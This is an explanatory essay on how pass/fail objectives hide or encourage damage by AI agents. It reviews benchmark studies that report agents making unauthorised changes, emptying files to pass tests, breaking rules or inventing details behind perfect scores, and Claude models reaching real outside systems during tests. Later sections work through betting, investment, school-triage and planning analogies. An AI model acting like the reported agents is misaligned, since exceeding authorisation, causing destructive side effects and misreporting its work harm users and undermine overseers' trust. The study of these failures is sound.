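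SABench measures breaches of authorisation, not the severity of harm, so a stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. About half of the runs with a violation, or 7.6% of all runs, included an unauthorised change that people outside the workspace could see. What counts as a breach is also partly a matter of opinion. Three outside volunteers judged 106 changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority matched the benchmark's verdict on 72 of the other 78.

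The researchers also told three of the models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the tasks, the instruction cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the goal rate fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, unauthorised changes fell from 18.3% of runs to 5.2%, and the goal rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Someone who looked only at the goal rate would conclude that the instruction had made the agent worse.

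### Coding tasks that invite damage

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for coding cases in which an agent completes the task and also does damage. They started from 200 ordinary command-line tasks. One language model made a small, innocent-looking change to the request and wrote a test for a particular harm, and a second model attempted the new version. Unless the second model passed the original test and also did the harm, the first model revised the request, for up to five versions in all. This produced 1,046 cases, and they kept the 150 that AI judges rated highest.

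In one of these tasks, the agent must write a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The altered request adds a requirement that running the script again must not add the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, so nothing remained to add. The user gets a correct merged file but loses the contents of the first file.

The researchers then tested four stronger models that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average, these models completed 95.1% of the tasks, but they caused the harm while succeeding in 58.2% of all runs and succeeded without it in only 37.0%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best, caused the harm while succeeding in 50.7% of runs. These rates are a poor guide to everyday coding, because every task had already led some agent to cause harm. But these stronger models still caused harm on tasks found with weaker ones,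 and the original tests detected none of it. Human reviewers checked 25 of the tasks and accepted 21 as valid, so some of the recorded harms are doubtful.

### Broken rules behind a perfect score

An agent can also reach the right result while breaking the rules it was given. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test, an agent talks to a customer and edits a database of flights, orders or phone plans. It gets a perfect score if the database and its final messages to the customer are correct. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built a tool called AgentPex that extracts rules from the agent's instructions and uses a language model to check each run against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke at least one rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which it got a perfect score.

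Many of these violations did no damage. In one run, a customer asked for help with clashing flights, and the agent correctly cancelled two of them. AgentPex marked it down for sending the customer a message while using a tool, for remarking that the new itinerary made more sense, and for not checking afterwards that the cancellations had gone through. Messages sent alongside a tool call made up 449 of the 723 violations in the Claude runs. In seven rarer but more worrying cases, another model, o4-mini, changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity. The 83% therefore measures rule-breaking, most of it minor, and is a poor guide to how often customers would be harmed.

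Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, focused on rules that matter more to customers. They examined runs on τ-bench, a similar test covering airlines and shops, and accepted a success only if the agent passed six further checks, including whether it followed company policy, reported prices and other data correctly, and did what it said it had done. About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed at least one check, as did 78% of Mistral Large 3's successes on the airline tasks. Mistral's errors included wrong refund sums and invented flight details. A language model checked the runs, but the researchers read all 131 suspect airline runs and confirmed about 94% of them.

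The extra checks also changed which model scored higher. On the shop tasks, Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking by 68% to 61% on success alone, but lost by 16% to 27% when runs had to pass every check. This stricter score is still pass/fail. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, it treats every violation as equally disqualifying, so a run fails whether the agent leaves a customer's question unanswered or invents a price.

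### Code that passes tests but not review

The maintainers of an open-source software project decide which changes to accept. Their decisions are a useful check on automatic tests because maintainers look at the whole change, not only at whether it fixes the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with test results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing who or what had written each patch. Most of the patches had passed the tests.

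Maintainers can be inconsistent or picky, so METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

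Only part of that gap is damage. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written. In the first case, the tests passed a patch they should have failed. Breaking other code is a side effect, and bad writing makes a working patch less valuable without necessarily harming anything else. The agents also had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model METR tested dates from 2025. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had earlier concluded that tests overestimate what agents can do. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the problems, but METR's reviewers also looked for faults such as missing documentation and hard-to-maintain code.

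Developers can build some of a maintainer's demands into the test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. The benchmark checks whether a patch breaks existing code and whether it changes only what it needs to. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero. At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set of 150. Pass/fail scoring can therefore penalise damage that somebody has thought to test for, but preparing such tasks takes a long time. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each one, or over 6,000 hours for the full set.

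Tests also reveal little about how an agent arrived at a patch. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,136 passing runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified with other successful runs on the same problems, and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". In 42 of these, the most common kind, the agent kept trying similar edits until one worked. Another 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps. The label is imperfect, since 15 of the lucky runs took an unusual but valid route. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

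Trial and error does little harm in a disposable copy of a project, but on a live database a failed attempt might delete something. Pass/fail scoring also hides differences among the failures. All 679 failing runs scored zero, although 54.9% of them had stayed fairly close to an approach that works and the rest had gone badly off track.

### Does pass/fail training cause the damage?

None of these benchmark studies trained a model, so they can't show whether rewarding success alone makes agents do more damage. To test this directly, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one with a reward for success alone and the other with a reward that also counts damage, then compare how much damage each did on new tasks. SABench compares finished models, but it can't isolate the effect of the reward because GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 differ in much more than their rewards.

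The individual cases suggest different explanations. An agent indifferent between successes will do damage if that makes success quicker or slightly more likely. The emptied file fits this pattern, since emptying it was an easy way to stop the script from adding text twice. The comment on the support ticket doesn't fit, because it took an extra step and did nothing for the goal. An agent that cared only about success, and then about speed, would have skipped it. A misplaced habit of being helpful seems a likelier explanation. Even the emptied file is weak evidence about training, because a hurried programmer might do the same.

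Pass/fail scoring might cause damage as well as hide it, because it can determine which agent runs are used to train other models. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the developers of several training datasets keep only the runs that passed. A model trained on such a dataset is trained to imitate lucky runs as well as careful ones. Sahoo and colleagues didn't measure whether this makes the model more careless.

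The most serious damage was found outside these benchmarks. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run offline, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, which it defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". It also found that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

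Anthropic searched its training for the source of this second fault and found no single cause. The biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training wasn't directly rewarding it. This is some evidence that rewards for success don't cause the whole problem. But the search didn't cover recklessness or compare pass/fail rewards with any other kind.

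## Why does treating all failures as equal reward reckless gambles?

Under a pass/fail objective, losing everything is no worse than falling slightly short. An agent that expects to fall short will therefore take any gamble that makes success more likely, however much it could lose. The same agent plays safe when a safe plan is most likely to succeed, so it isn't seeking risk for its own sake. The clearest examples come from betting and investment, where the goal is a sum of money and the best strategy can be calculated exactly.

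### Bold play

A gambler has $25 and needs $100. The casino's only game is an even-money bet that she wins 40% of the time, and she can stake any amount she has, as often as she likes. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that when the odds are against her, her best strategy is "bold play", which means staking everything she has on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

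Bold play stakes the $25 and then, if she wins, the resulting $50. She needs to win both bets, so her chance of success is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, compares this with betting a dollar at a time until she has either $100 or nothing. If *p* is the chance of winning a bet and *q* the chance of losing it, a gambler who starts with *x* dollars and makes one-dollar bets reaches *a* dollars with probability

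((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1).

In this case, that is about 6 in 100 trillion. The same formula works for larger fixed bets if we count her money in units of the bet.

| Strategy | Chance of reaching $100 | Average total staked | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet $1 each time | 6 in 100 trillion | $125 | almost $0 |
| Bet $5 each time | 0.2% | $124 | $0.20 |
| Bet $25 each time | 12.3% | $63 | $12.30 |
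| Bold play | 16% | $45 | $16 |
| Walk away | 0% | $0 | $25 |

The figures in the second column follow from those in the third. On average she loses 20 cents of every dollar she stakes. She plays until she has $0 or $100, so her average final sum is $100 times her chance of success. The strategy with the best chance is therefore the one that stakes the least money in total. Small bets lower her chance, even though they look prudent, because she plays for longer and the casino takes its share of each bet.

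Walking away leaves her with more money on average than any of the betting strategies, but it ranks last under a pass/fail objective because going home with $25 counts as the same failure as going home with nothing. Even the one-dollar bets rank higher, since they have a 6 in 100 trillion chance of succeeding.

Bold play is optimal if she can't improve on it by making a different first bet and then playing boldly. If she stakes $10 first, for example, her chance falls from 16% to 13.5%.

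Bold play sometimes stakes only part of her money. With $75 she stakes $25, so a loss still leaves her with $50, and her overall chance of success is 64%. Other strategies can also be optimal, so a small bet doesn't prove that she is being cautious. With $60, bold play stakes $40, but Siegrist describes another strategy that stakes $10 and has the same chance of reaching $100, about 46.5%.

### When bold play is no longer best

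If the odds favour the gambler, she should make small bets instead. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, one-dollar bets take her from $25 to $100 about 99.996% of the time, while bold play succeeds only 36% of the time. Small bets let her survive losses while her advantage adds up. At exactly even odds, every strategy that ends with $0 or $100 succeeds 25% of the time. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) shows that a gambler who doesn't know the odds can still come close to the best possible chance of success, whatever the odds are.

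Casinos often limit the size of a bet. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) reports that bold play, reduced to fit the limit, is still optimal if the limit divides evenly into the target. Under other limits, it may not be. Suppose the limit is $30 and a gambler has $49 and wants $100. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19, and three wins in a row take her only to $98. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins take her to exactly $100. When each bet is very unlikely to win, needing three wins instead of four outweighs any other difference, so the $29 bet is better. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) proved that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, some slightly smaller bet beats bold play at some point, however small the casino's advantage.

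These exceptions change how much she bets, but they give her no reason to stop. A limit on each bet can even leave her worse off. If the limit is $1, the best she can do is bet a dollar at a time, so she almost certainly loses all $25. Limiting each bet won't protect her money without a limit on her total losses.

Rising targets have a similar effect. In *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005) imagine a man who has $20,000 and owes a loan shark $100,000. The loan shark will kill him at dawn unless he pays in full, but lets him gamble at a casino where each bet increases the debt. Bold play tends to finish quickly, which helps when the debt is growing, and it is still optimal at a casino with even-money bets and unfavourable odds. But if a winning bet pays twice the stake and each bet raises the debt by 60%, some other strategy does better.

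For this man, all failures really are equal, because keeping the $20,000 would do him no good. If the debt stays fixed and he wins each even-money bet 40% of the time, bold play saves his life about 11% of the time. The same strategy would be foolish for someone who merely wanted $100,000. A pass/fail objective makes an agent act as if its life depended on reaching the target, even when its owner would merely like to reach it.

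### Deadlines

Favourable odds make patience worthwhile only if there is enough time. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning each bet, but only two bets left, can turn $25 into $100 only by staking everything twice. Similarly, an investor with a deadline has favourable odds because shares tend to rise over time, but a cautious portfolio may not grow fast enough.

Sid Browne worked out how an investor can get the best possible chance of reaching a wealth goal by a fixed date. In the simplest version, the investor can hold one stock or cash, trade continuously and borrow freely, but can't end up in debt. Let *x* be current wealth, *b* the goal and *T* the number of years left. Volatility measures how widely the stock's return varies over a year, and *θ* is the stock's average return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility. If cash earns no interest, the best chance of success is

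Φ(Φ⁻¹(*x*/*b*) + *θ*√*T*).

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If the bank pays interest, *x* is instead what current wealth would grow to there by the deadline.

For example, an investor might have $50 and need $100 in a year. The stock has a volatility of 20% and *θ* is 0.4, so the stock earns 8% a year on average. The investor already has half the goal, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and the best chance of reaching it is Φ(0.4), or 65.5%. The other 34.5% of the time, the investor loses everything. An investor who put the $50 into the stock and held it for the year would have less than a 0.1% chance of doubling it.

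The best strategy amounts to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the stock ends above a certain price and nothing otherwise. In this market, $50 buys an option that pays $100 if the stock finishes the year above about 98% of its current price. Because the stock tends to rise, that happens 65.5% of the time. If the stock earned no more than cash on average, the same option would pay out only half the time. The *θ*√*T* term in the formula accounts for the improvement from the stock's extra return.

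This is the best use of the money because dollars above $100, and dollars left over after a failure, add nothing to the objective. The investor should therefore spend everything on having exactly $100 in as many situations as possible. A payout in a crash is the most expensive to buy in advance, because that is when everyone wants money. So the investor arranges to have $100 in the cheaper situations and nothing in a crash.

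The investor doesn't need to find someone selling such an option, because buying and selling the stock in the right amounts produces the same result. At any moment, the right amount of stock to hold is

*b* · φ(Φ⁻¹(*x*/*b*)) / (*σ*√*T*),

where φ is the height of the bell curve and *σ* is the volatility. The table shows the result for investors at different distances from the goal.

| Share of the goal in hand | Best chance with a year left | Stock held with a year left | Stock held with a month left |
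|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 6.4 times wealth | 22 times wealth |
| 50% | 65.5% | 4 times wealth | 14 times wealth |
| 90% | 95.4% | 1 times wealth | 3.4 times wealth |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.13 times wealth | 0.47 times wealth |

For comparison, an investor who values every doubling of wealth equally, a common model of moderate caution, would hold stock worth 2 times wealth in this market, regardless of the goal or the deadline. The pass/fail investor with half the goal starts by holding 4 times wealth. If that investor still has only half the goal a month before the deadline, the holding rises to 14 times wealth. A stock with 20% volatility typically moves by about 6% in a month, so only a very large holding could double the money in time. Even then, the chance of success is just under 55%. A language model whose only objective is to win has the same reason to gamble when it is losing late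 in a game.

The bottom rows show the same investor being careful, keeping most of the money in cash with 99% of the goal in hand and a year to go. If cash earns 5% a year, an investor with $96 can put it all in the bank and be sure of reaching a $100 goal in a year, and so has no reason to own stock. Browne (1999), in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability*, found that strategies of this kind have attractive features but also carry "substantial investment risk". Someone who watched only investors who were ahead might not notice that risk.

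### Buying success with worse failures

Browne's investor can't lose more than $50. If the investor could go into debt, a pass/fail objective would favour doing so, because accepting a bigger loss in the event of failure would let the investor succeed in more situations.

If the investor can end up owing as much as *L*, Browne's formula gives the best chance of success when *L* is added to both current wealth and the goal. With *L* at $100, *x*/*b* becomes 150/200, and the chance of success rises from 65.5% to about 86%. The other 14% of the time, the investor owes $100. If the debt can reach $900, the chance of success rises to about 98%, with a 2% chance of owing $900. The chance of success approaches 100% as the possible debt grows.

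An agent can therefore raise its success rate by making its failures rarer but far worse. In this example, the investor's average wealth rises too, since the stock earns more than cash. But most people would refuse a 2% chance of owing nine times what they hope to have. A record of successes would be weak evidence about that risk, because a failure would occur only about once in fifty attempts on average.

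### Limits on the chance of a large loss

Banks and investment funds often control risk with Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has only a given probability of exceeding over a given period. If the one-year VaR at 1% is $10 million, there is a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in the year. A limit on VaR is a pass/fail test for losses. It restricts the probability of exceeding a threshold but not the size of the loss beyond it, so a loss of $11 million counts the same as a loss of $1 billion.

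Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied how such a limit affects an investor who otherwise has ordinary graded preferences, wanting more money but disliking risk. The investor must keep the probability of finishing below some minimum wealth to, say, 1%. The best strategy divides possible futures into three groups:

- If the market does well, the investor's wealth rises with it, much as it would without the limit.
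- If the market does moderately badly, the investor finishes with exactly the minimum.
- In the worst 1% of futures, the investor has no protection at all.

The rule lets the investor go without protection 1% of the time. Protection against the worst crashes costs the most, so the investor leaves those uncovered. Paying for protection in moderately bad markets also leaves less money for both good markets and the worst crashes. In the worst crashes, the investor therefore ends up with less than if there had been no rule.

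One of Basak and Shapiro's examples has an investor who values every doubling of wealth equally and invests $100 for a year. By their formulas, the investor has about a 28% chance of finishing below $90 if nothing limits that risk. A limit that caps the chance at 1% prevents moderate losses, so the investor never finishes between about $40 and $90. But it makes the worst 1% of outcomes somewhat worse, leaving the investor with about $40 or less instead of about $45 or less.

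It also creates a reason to gamble. When the deadline is near and the market is close to the border between moderately bad and very bad, the investor may hold more stock than an unrestricted investor would, hoping to get back to the minimum. Basak and Shapiro show that the investor's strategy includes a position in binary options, and this part of the portfolio exactly matches that of Browne's investor.

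They propose limiting the expected loss instead. The rule takes the amount by which wealth falls below the minimum in each possible future, weights it by that future's probability and the price of money in it, and caps the total. A larger shortfall now counts more toward the cap, so the investor buys some protection even against the worst crashes. The investor ends up with more than an unrestricted investor in those crashes, and never puts a larger share of wealth into stock.

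In many of the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst futures were only 1% to 10% larger under the VaR limit than with no limit. They were 2 to 10 times as large as under the expected-loss limit, but mostly because that limit reduced losses so effectively.

### Does this happen in real markets?

Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), modelled a market in which half the investors had a VaR limit, which capped their chance of finishing below a set minimum. The limit usually made the market calmer and moderate falls less likely. In very bad conditions, though, the restricted investors switched to an "all or nothing" strategy, buying more stock to try to get back above the minimum. When the cap was 5%, falls of more than 25% became more likely than in a market without limits.

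Berkelaar and colleagues point out that people often gamble when they are behind, even without a pass/fail rule. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choices, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. An investor with such preferences is careful above that point and gambles below it. So if a trader takes big risks after losing money, a pass/fail rule isn't necessarily the cause.

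The strongest challenge to Basak and Shapiro is that their limit applies to wealth on one future date, while real firms recalculate VaR every day or week. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* models a trader whose limit is recalculated continually, and finds that the trader always takes less risk than one with no limit and is less likely to suffer extreme losses.

Browne's investor shows why frequent checks help. A month before the deadline, the investor wants to hold stock worth 14 times their wealth. If daily returns follow a bell curve, a rule allowing at most a 1% chance of losing more than a tenth of the portfolio in a day would cap the holding at about 3.4 times their wealth. The rule applies every day, so the investor can't make one huge bet after things go badly.

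Checking more often doesn't always remove the problem. Basak and Shapiro report that when they applied their limit at several dates, the best strategy kept the same general form. The difference may be that the daily rule restricts what the trader holds now, while theirs tests only how much wealth is left at each date. The daily rule also depends on the trader holding ordinary stock, because a stock holding that can lose a great deal usually also has a high chance of losing a moderate amount. A contract whose only risk is a 0.9% chance of losing everything would pass a 1% limit every day. *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, a thesis, tested a limit on the chance of loss and a limit on expected loss, each with an extra check partway through the period. The extra check improved both, but the expected-loss limit still prevented extreme losses better.

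### When to expect an agent to gamble

An agent with a pass/fail objective gambles when a risky plan offers a better chance of success than any safe one. Whether one does can depend on how much time the agent has. Suppose the agent in the database migration has a tested method that takes two hours, works 95% of the time and otherwise stops safely with the work half done. It also has an untested shortcut that takes twenty minutes, works 30% of the time and otherwise destroys the database.

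The agent chooses the tested method when it has two hours left, which looks responsible. When it has only one hour left, the tested method can't finish, so it takes the shortcut. The owner values a clean success at 100, a safe stop at 50 and a destroyed database at −500. For the owner, the shortcut therefore has an expected value of −320, compared with 50 for working for an hour and stopping safely.

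With three hours left, the agent tries the tested method first. If that fails, it has an hour to spare and tries the shortcut. The second attempt raises its chance of success from 95% to 96.5% but adds a 3.5% chance of destroying the database, so the plan's value to the owner falls from 97.5 to 79. Extra time therefore makes the agent safer at first, but it also leaves time for a last gamble.

A more demanding goal increases risk-taking, just as a shorter deadline does. With $50 and a year to go, Browne's investor would hold stock worth 1.5 times their wealth to reach $60, 4 times to reach $100 and 6.4 times to reach $200. An owner who sets an ambitious target to get more effort from an agent may get more risk instead. If the target is completely out of reach, every plan has zero chance of success, and the agent is indifferent between stopping safely and destroying the database. In practice,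 the agent will usually find some desperate plan with a tiny chance of working and prefer it to stopping safely.

Removing the dangerous options prevents the gamble without changing the objective. An agent without permission to overwrite the original database can't take the shortcut, just as an investor who can't borrow can't hold 14 times their wealth in stock. But this works only for dangers the owner has thought of. A restriction on single actions may also fail if the agent can do the same damage in small steps, as the gambler does with her one-dollar bets.

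An agent may also avoid the shortcut because it needs the database later. Suppose it earns one point for each job it completes, and after the migration it expects ten more jobs, each with a 90% chance of success if the database survives. The shortcut gains 0.3 points on average but has a 70% chance of losing the nine points the agent expects from later jobs, so the agent stops safely. Each job is still pass/fail, but the total score is not, and a destroyed database lowers it much more than an unfinished migration does. On the last job, there are no future points to protect, so the agent takes the shortcut.

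## Why does a pass/fail objective neglect partial progress?

A pass/fail objective gives no credit for getting closer to success, so an agent with many cases and limited effort will work on those where effort is most likely to turn a failure into a success, and ignore those that look hopeless or safe. The best evidence comes from poverty programmes and schools, where the cases are people. Artificial agents have related problems. Once an agent can no longer succeed, it has no reason to limit the damage. And under a widely used training method, a language model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all failed, even if one of them nearly worked.

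### Where the effort goes

Suppose a school wants as many pupils as possible to score at least 60 on a test. An hour of extra teaching raises a pupil's expected score by one point, but luck moves the actual score above or below that, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a pupil expected to score 60, one more hour raises the chance of passing by about 4 percentage points. For a pupil expected to score 40 or 80, it adds about half a point, and at 30 or 90 almost nothing.

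A weak pupil may still be worth helping if the school is willing to spend many hours, because each hour makes the next more useful until the pupil's expected score reaches the pass mark. If the school values one more pass at 30 hours of teaching, it does best to raise each pupil it helps to an expected score of 66. Beyond that, another hour raises the pupil's chance of passing by less than 1 in 30.

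| Expected score without help | Extra hours | Chance of passing, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 2%, 2% |
| 47 | 0 | 10%, 10% |
| 48 | 18 | 12%, 73% |
| 55 | 11 | 31%, 73% |
| 60 | 6 | 50%, 73% |
| 70 | 0 | 84%, 84% |

The pupil on 48 gets the most help, and the pupil on 47 gets none. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) derived this pattern from a more general model in *Left Behind By Design*. Among the pupils who get help, the weakest get the most, but some pupils at either end of the range may get none.

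Raising the pass mark can make things worse for weak pupils. If it goes up to 70, the school helps pupils with expected scores from 58 to 75 instead of 48 to 65, so those between 48 and 57 lose their extra teaching. Neal and Schanzenbach point out that this isn't inevitable. A higher pass mark also means more failures, and if each additional failure hurts the school more than the last, the school may help pupils with lower expected scores too.

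### Counting the poor

The most common measure of poverty is the headcount, the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. It applies a pass/fail test to each person, and a government that tries to minimise the headcount will follow the same rule as the school.

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives an example with a poverty line of $1,100. Four people are poor, and lifting all of them to the line would take $2,420, but the policymaker has only $1,000. Lifting the richest of the four takes $100, and lifting the second richest takes $300. The remaining $600 isn't enough to lift either of the others to the line, so a policymaker who aims only to reduce the headcount has no incentive to spend it. The headcount falls by half, but the two poorest people gain nothing.

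Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, showed that for any budget and any set of incomes, the way to minimise the headcount is to start with the richest of the poor and work downwards until the money runs out. Minimising a measure that gives extra weight to large shortfalls means starting with the poorest instead.

Bourguignon and Fields assumed that the policymaker can give money but not take it away. Without that restriction, a policymaker could lower the headcount by taking money from the poorest and giving it to people just below the poverty line. Suppose the line is $10 a day and three people live on $2, $6 and $9.50. If the government takes $1 from the first person and gives it to the third, their incomes become $1, $6 and $10.50. The number of poor people falls from three to two, so the policy counts as an improvement, although the poorest person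 has lost half their income.

In *Poverty* (1976), the economist Amartya Sen proposed two conditions that rule this out. His monotonicity axiom requires a poverty measure to rise whenever someone below the line loses income and nothing else changes. His transfer axiom requires it to rise whenever someone below the line loses income to anyone richer. The headcount violates both, because it does not change when the poorest person loses a dollar, and it falls when that dollar lifts someone else over the line.

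Sen noted that a vigorous debate about whether rural poverty in India had increased relied almost entirely on the headcount, a count of the people below the poverty line. The researchers had taken great care with their data on consumption and prices, then reduced it all to this count.

### What happened in Chicago

Few governments would take from the poor to improve their statistics, but schools face milder versions of the same incentive. Neal and Schanzenbach studied two reforms in Chicago. In 1996, the school district introduced a system that put elementary schools on probation based mainly on how many pupils reached the national norm in reading. In 2002, Illinois began applying the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that penalises schools where too few pupils reach a set standard, called proficiency.

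For each reform, Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders who took a test soon after it with fifth-graders who had taken the test before it, when much less depended on the result. They used the earlier pupils' scores to predict a fifth-grade score from a pupil's third-grade scores, then checked whether the later pupils did better than predicted. They did this separately for ten groups of roughly 2,000 pupils each, ranked by third-grade scores.

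After the 2002 reform, pupils in the third to ninth groups did better than predicted in both reading and maths. The sixth group gained the most, with just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in maths. The bottom two groups showed no gains, and the lowest group's maths scores were about 0.04 standard deviations below those predicted. Without the reform, pupils in these two groups would have had less than a 10% chance of reaching either standard.

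The 1996 reform had similar effects. Several groups in the middle made about an extra month's progress in reading, while pupils at both ends gained nothing or did slightly worse. This pattern didn't appear when Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders from 2004 and 2005, who had taken their tests under broadly the same rules.

After the 1996 reform, Chicago's sixth-graders also had to attend summer school if they scored below a cutoff in reading or maths. These cutoffs were much lower than the standards for schools, and even pupils in the bottom group had almost a 20% chance of reaching each cutoff. Sixth-graders gained more than fifth-graders in every group, and there was some evidence of gains even in the bottom group. Teachers may have helped weaker pupils more because the cutoffs were within their reach, but the threat of summer school also gave pupils a reason to work harder.

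Neal and Schanzenbach had no direct measure of what teachers did. If schools chose lessons that suited pupils near the pass mark, scores would follow the same pattern even if no one had decided to give up on any pupil. The rule also doesn't explain why the third group of fifth-graders gained after the 1996 reform, since fewer than 5% of them would normally have passed. But some schools did make deliberate choices. A staff member at a middle school in Rockville, Maryland, told the *Washington Post*, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The staff also had to cross off those who would pass if they took the test the next day, and concentrate on the rest.

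### Why other studies found no triage

Education researchers call this pattern educational triage, and several have found little sign of it. Ladd and Lauen (2009), in *Status versus Growth*, used ten years of test scores from North Carolina, where schools had to meet targets for both how many pupils were proficient and how much they improved. They found little or no evidence that either target led schools to ignore pupils far below the standard. The proficiency target did lower the reading scores of stronger pupils, as expected for safe cases under a pass/fail rule.

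Ladd and Lauen also describe a seven-state study by Dale Ballou and Matthew Springer, who found little or no harm to the lowest performers and no consistent neglect of the highest. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* reports that in one state, pupils already above the standard gained more than triage would predict, even in failing schools.

Evidence from Texas is mixed. Randall Reback found larger gains among pupils whose scores could most improve their school's rating. Yet when a school had a realistic chance of a better rating, its weakest pupils also did better than expected, including those with no chance of passing. Ladd and Lauen report Reback's suggestion that schools under pressure in maths improved basic teaching for everyone, while schools under pressure in reading took pupils out of class for individual or small-group lessons. The claim that a pass/fail objective neglects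 partial progress assumes that a school can choose which pupils to help, but better maths lessons help the whole class even if the school is only trying to help some of it.

The difficulty of the standard probably explains more of the disagreement. If the pass mark is low enough, the pupils just below it are the weakest in the school, and a school that cares only about passes will help them. *Measure for Measure* (2014) found that teachers in a large urban district concentrated on pupils close to proficiency, so easier standards narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils on the tests that counted towards a school's rating, and harder standards widened it.

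North Carolina raised its standard in maths in 2006 and in reading in 2008. Lauen and Gaddis (2016), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, found that low achievers then fell further behind pupils near grade level, especially in the lowest-achieving schools. Sparks (2012) reported that an earlier version of the study, covering 1.9 million pupils, attributed triage to strict federal penalties combined with rising standards, not to either alone. A comparison within one state is stronger evidence than a comparison between states, because much else about the schools stayed the same when the standard rose.

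The measured effect also depends on the test. *Measure for Measure* found no effect on inequality in scores on tests of similar skills that didn't count towards a school's rating. Teachers had apparently given pupils near the pass mark extra practice in the skills that earned marks on the official test. If so, those pupils learned less than their official scores suggested, and the neglected pupils missed out on less.

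### When success is no longer possible

Even when a pupil is certain to fail, teachers usually have other reasons to care about them. An agent with only a pass/fail objective has no such reasons, and this affects what it does after a single task goes wrong.

Suppose an agent has to finish a database migration by midnight. At 11:50 it discovers that it needs another hour, and that a script it started earlier will destroy the database unless somebody stops it. The owner would much prefer that the agent stop the script, which would leave the work safely half done. But under a pass/fail objective both choices count equally as failures, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it breaks ties by choosing the option that takes less effort, it will let the script run, because stopping it takes one more command.

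Prohibitions can fail in the same way. To protect twenty backups, an owner might count the deletion of any one as failure. That works until the agent deletes one by accident. The run has then failed whatever the agent does next, so it has no reason to spare the other nineteen.

In probabilistic planning, where actions have uncertain effects, a dead end is a state from which the goal is unreachable. In a standard version of the problem, each action has a cost and the agent looks for the plan that reaches the goal at the lowest average cost. This works well if some plan is certain to reach the goal. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) asked what the agent should do when every plan might lead to a dead end.

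Kolobov and colleagues considered charging a fixed penalty for reaching a dead end. Suppose the penalty is 100, and the only action in some state costs 2 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal, but otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of that state is 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101, which is worse than already being in a dead end, even though the agent could still reach the goal. A larger penalty would fix this case, but they point out that for any penalty, there can be a state where acting costs just enough to cause the same problem. Letting the agent give up at any time and incur the penalty once would solve it, since no state could then cost more than a dead end.

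An infinite penalty for dead ends is no better. If every plan has some chance of reaching a dead end, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so the agent can't use expected cost to choose between them. It could compare their chances of reaching the goal instead, but then it would be using the pass/fail objective again.

A finite penalty gives the agent a reason to weigh the downsides of trying against the chance of success. But if the penalty is the same for every dead end, the agent still has no reason to prefer stopping safely to destroying a database.

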